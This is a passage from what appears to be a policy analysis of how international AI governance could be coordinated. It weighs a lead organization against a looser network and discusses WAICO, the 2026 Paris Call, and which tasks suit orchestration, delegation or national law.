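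Rival governments can also deal with each other directly in the meantime, without an agency or a lead organization. The Carnegie Endowment paper recommends confidence-building measures, voluntary steps like those that reduced mistrust between the Cold War powers and complemented their arms control talks. These measures cannot replace inspections, but they may make them easier to agree on later.

### The case for having no leader

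By contrast, *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a Brookings commentary by Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), calls efforts to consolidate AI governance "premature and ill-suited" to the problem. AI is changing quickly, and even developers do not fully understand their models, so nobody can be sure which rules will work. Kerry and colleagues therefore want many groups to try different approaches. They accept that some of this work will overlap, because if one effort fails or stalls, the others can continue.

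Recent history gives some support to the case for a looser network. Between May and November 2023, the G7 began the Hiroshima process, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from major developers, and governments met at Bletchley Park, all without one organization in charge. The national institutes may be even better evidence, because they later fixed the problems in their first joint test within months without any organization above them.

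Kerry and colleagues also compare AI governance with that of the internet, which has no central governing body. Loosely connected organizations maintain the standards that let networks exchange data. One of these organizations is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit that manages domain names. The US government had a role in ICANN but gave it up, leaving its board accountable to the internet's "stakeholders". Kerry and colleagues admit that AI raises a much broader set of policy questions. They also note that the internet's openness helped harmful information spread and that engineers had to add much of its security later.

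ICANN also shows when a network needs a single coordinator. Two organizations cannot use the same domain name, so somebody has to keep the list. Most AI policy does not need a single coordinator, since Brazil and Japan can have different national strategies without causing each other much trouble. Incident reporting is an exception, because an alert is of little use if nobody knows where to send it, and governments cannot combine reports that use incompatible formats, as financial regulators found with derivatives data.

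Trying many approaches is also less useful if nobody compares the results, and the UN panel found that this comparison seldom happens in AI governance. A network could compare the results itself, but each member has more reason to promote its own scheme than to find out whether a competitor's works better. A lead organization with no scheme of its own would be better placed to compare them.

The proposal is also closer to orchestration than it sounds. Kerry and colleagues' main example is the G7's work through the OECD on the Hiroshima code, which was orchestration, although they call the two organizations "hubs". Their objection is therefore stronger against a single leader for all of AI than against a lead organization for one task.

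### Strengthening the existing institutions

In their Carnegie Endowment paper, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick also expect AI to be governed by a regime complex instead of a single institution. They argue that this suits AI because different institutions can work on different problems at the same time, each can have the members its task requires, and governments can make progress without negotiating a treaty.

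They are more worried than Kerry and colleagues about the drawbacks. Without a "high-level conductor to orchestrate" the work, they expect gaps, duplication and inconsistent rules, and they think dissatisfied countries will turn to other bodies or set up rival ones. They cite cyberspace, where disagreement among the major powers led to extreme fragmentation. Kerry and colleagues use nearly the same field as a model. Both can be right, because engineers agreed on how computers should exchange data while governments continued to disagree about security and censorship. Similarly, countries will probably find it easier to agree on methods for testing AI than on limits to what states may build.

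Negotiating shared principles early, as Klein and Patrick want countries to do, is unlikely to be enough to hold the regime complex together. All G20 members support fairness in AI, but Roberts and colleagues observe that the EU applies the principle by banning facial recognition technologies, while China, in the name of social stability, permits software that recognizes people's ethnicity. They also report that fewer than a quarter of the countries that adopted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics had worked with UNESCO on the policy tools it proposed.

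Roberts and colleagues propose a more active approach, which would leave the existing institutions in place but get them to share information, form partnerships, settle conflicts between their rules and work towards common goals developed by an expert body. They would like the UN to provide this body but doubt that it can, and they note that other countries gave the UK's AI institute a lukewarm reception. As a stopgap, they propose the OECD. The G20 would assign it specific projects, as it has on international tax, to make up for the OECD's narrow membership.

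This is orchestration, though it isn't called that. The UN has since created an expert panel, but governments have barred it from recommending policy, so it cannot set common goals the way Roberts and colleagues wanted. It can tell the other institutions what evidence is missing, but someone else would have to persuade them to look for it.

Roberts and colleagues cite the turn to voluntary climate action after the Copenhagen conference as a precedent. They concede that governments and companies have broken climate pledges, but cite research suggesting that the boldest pledges have been the most credible. The precedent looks weaker now because many climate initiatives have produced nothing relevant. Voluntary action may still have been better than waiting for a treaty, but a similar AI regime would need closer follow-up.

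### Three attempts to lead

WAICO, which China set up in Shanghai, soon grew beyond its 29 founding members. Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Tanzania and Iran, signed its founding agreement on 31 July 2026, according to Fudan University (2026). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but China Economic Review points out that it is outside the UN system.

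Xinhua reports that Xi Jinping presented WAICO as China's answer to the call of the Global South. He also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years. If all the places went to the other countries that signed in July, each would get fewer than 30 a year. That could matter a great deal to a ministry with no AI specialists, though it would not transform a country's AI industry. It is also more than the UN's own AI bodies can afford to offer.

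The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly that would build on the UN's digital office, ODET, to coordinate the work of different agencies. The platform would also set standards and have "necessary implementation and oversight authority", and international conventions could gradually bind its members. The paper comes from a programme led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, though people at Chinese institutions wrote it.

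The plan would therefore begin with coordination and add powers later. Its first stage is realistic, since ODET already coordinates UN agencies, though with very few staff. The later stages would require the US to accept the kind of UN control over AI that it has already rejected. The plan also criticizes countries that write rules in "small cliques", but it praises China's proposal for WAICO, which has since become another centre outside the UN. WAICO and the UN could complement each other if WAICO concentrated on training and left rules to the UN.

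France made the third attempt on 9 November 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text and lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including the UK, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six governments and ten companies. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting.

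The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository. Developers also committed to having ways to shut down models under their control, including during training, which is a more specific promise than most in this field. But outside evaluation is required only "where appropriate", and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. On serious incidents, the signatories saw value in sharing information faster but agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help.

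The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents the declaration as building on earlier efforts, such as the Hiroshima process and the commitments developers made in Seoul. It also recognizes that the network of national AI institutes can help make test results comparable. The network is a sensible intermediary, but only four of its ten members (Canada, France, Japan and the UK) come from countries that signed. The declaration does not name anyone to run the repository. France can sustain the promises while it is interested, but a future host may prefer to launch its own initiative, as hosts of the UN climate conferences tend to do.

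### Who gains from having a choice of leaders?

Countries can benefit when several leaders court them. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) examines 327 documents from 2015 to 2024 by four groups: the G20, the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). ASEAN takes part in American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at the same time so that no single power dominates. The African Union is building its own institutions so that it can help write global rules instead of just receiving them.

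Turobov and colleagues also found that all four groups had the same ten priorities, and argue that different rules can often achieve the same result. If so, competition between leaders need not split the world into incompatible camps. But official documents show what governments announced, not what they gained, and some of the shared priorities, such as "digital economy" and "policy development", are so broad that agreement on them means little.

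The benefits of having several leaders are clearest when those leaders offer material support. A government that wants training or computing power can accept China's offer and still ask the UN or the OECD for more, which gives each leader a reason to be generous.

The disadvantage is that no leader can easily attach conditions. Klein and Patrick explain that countries seeking civilian nuclear power had to accept strict safeguards because they had no alternative supplier. They warn that Western donors who attach strict conditions to AI assistance may push countries towards China. A lead organization that required national institutes to publish their test methods would have the same problem if another leader offered computing power without conditions.

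National institutes and standards bodies have less to gain, because many are short of expert time. An institute that has to report the same incident in three formats has less time to test models. Competition also helps companies avoid demanding rules. Roberts and colleagues note that companies can already choose among AI standards from ISO and IEC, the IEEE and the ITU.

Hanrieder's work on the WHO suggests that new organizations tend to help a leader that is already focal and hinder one that is not. AI has no focal leader for most tasks, so new ones are more likely to pull intermediaries in different directions. Rival leaders could limit the damage by using the same format for incident reports and accepting each other's test methods, while still competing over training and investment, where competition does more good.

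### Matching tasks to arrangements

Different tasks can have different arrangements. The table below is a judgement based mainly on how much each task could burden those who have to cooperate. "Delegation" means delegation to an international agency, and "neither" means national governments have to act under their own laws.

| Task | Arrangement | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Shared science | Orchestration | Researchers want governments to read their work, and most of it is already public. A lead organization can point out missing evidence and ask institutes to supply it. It will seldom get unpublished results that embarrass a domestic company. |
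| Test methods | Orchestration | The institutes already agree on some methods by themselves, so a small secretariat would be enough. It could add most by paying for computing and translation and by helping countries that have no institute. |
| Standards | Orchestration for record-keeping and reporting; neither for limits on releasing models | Standards bodies accept outside help but choose their own projects. Companies that help write standards are unlikely to support a limit that could stop their own products, so legislators would have to impose it. |
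| Incident alerts | Orchestration for a common format and contact points; neither for the duty to report | Everyone benefits from knowing whom to tell and how. A company with a serious failure has reasons to keep quiet, so national law has to require it to report. |
| Verification | Delegation | Rival states need assurance that others are keeping to an agreed limit, and inspectors need a right of access that does not depend on goodwill. Until governments agree to this, institutes can develop the methods and rivals can try confidence-building measures. |
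| Enforcement | Neither for now | Volunteers cannot impose penalties, and the US and China have not agreed to let an international agency do so. National authorities and the EU can penalize companies under their own laws. Delegation would become realistic if the main AI powers first agreed on limits and on how to verify them. |
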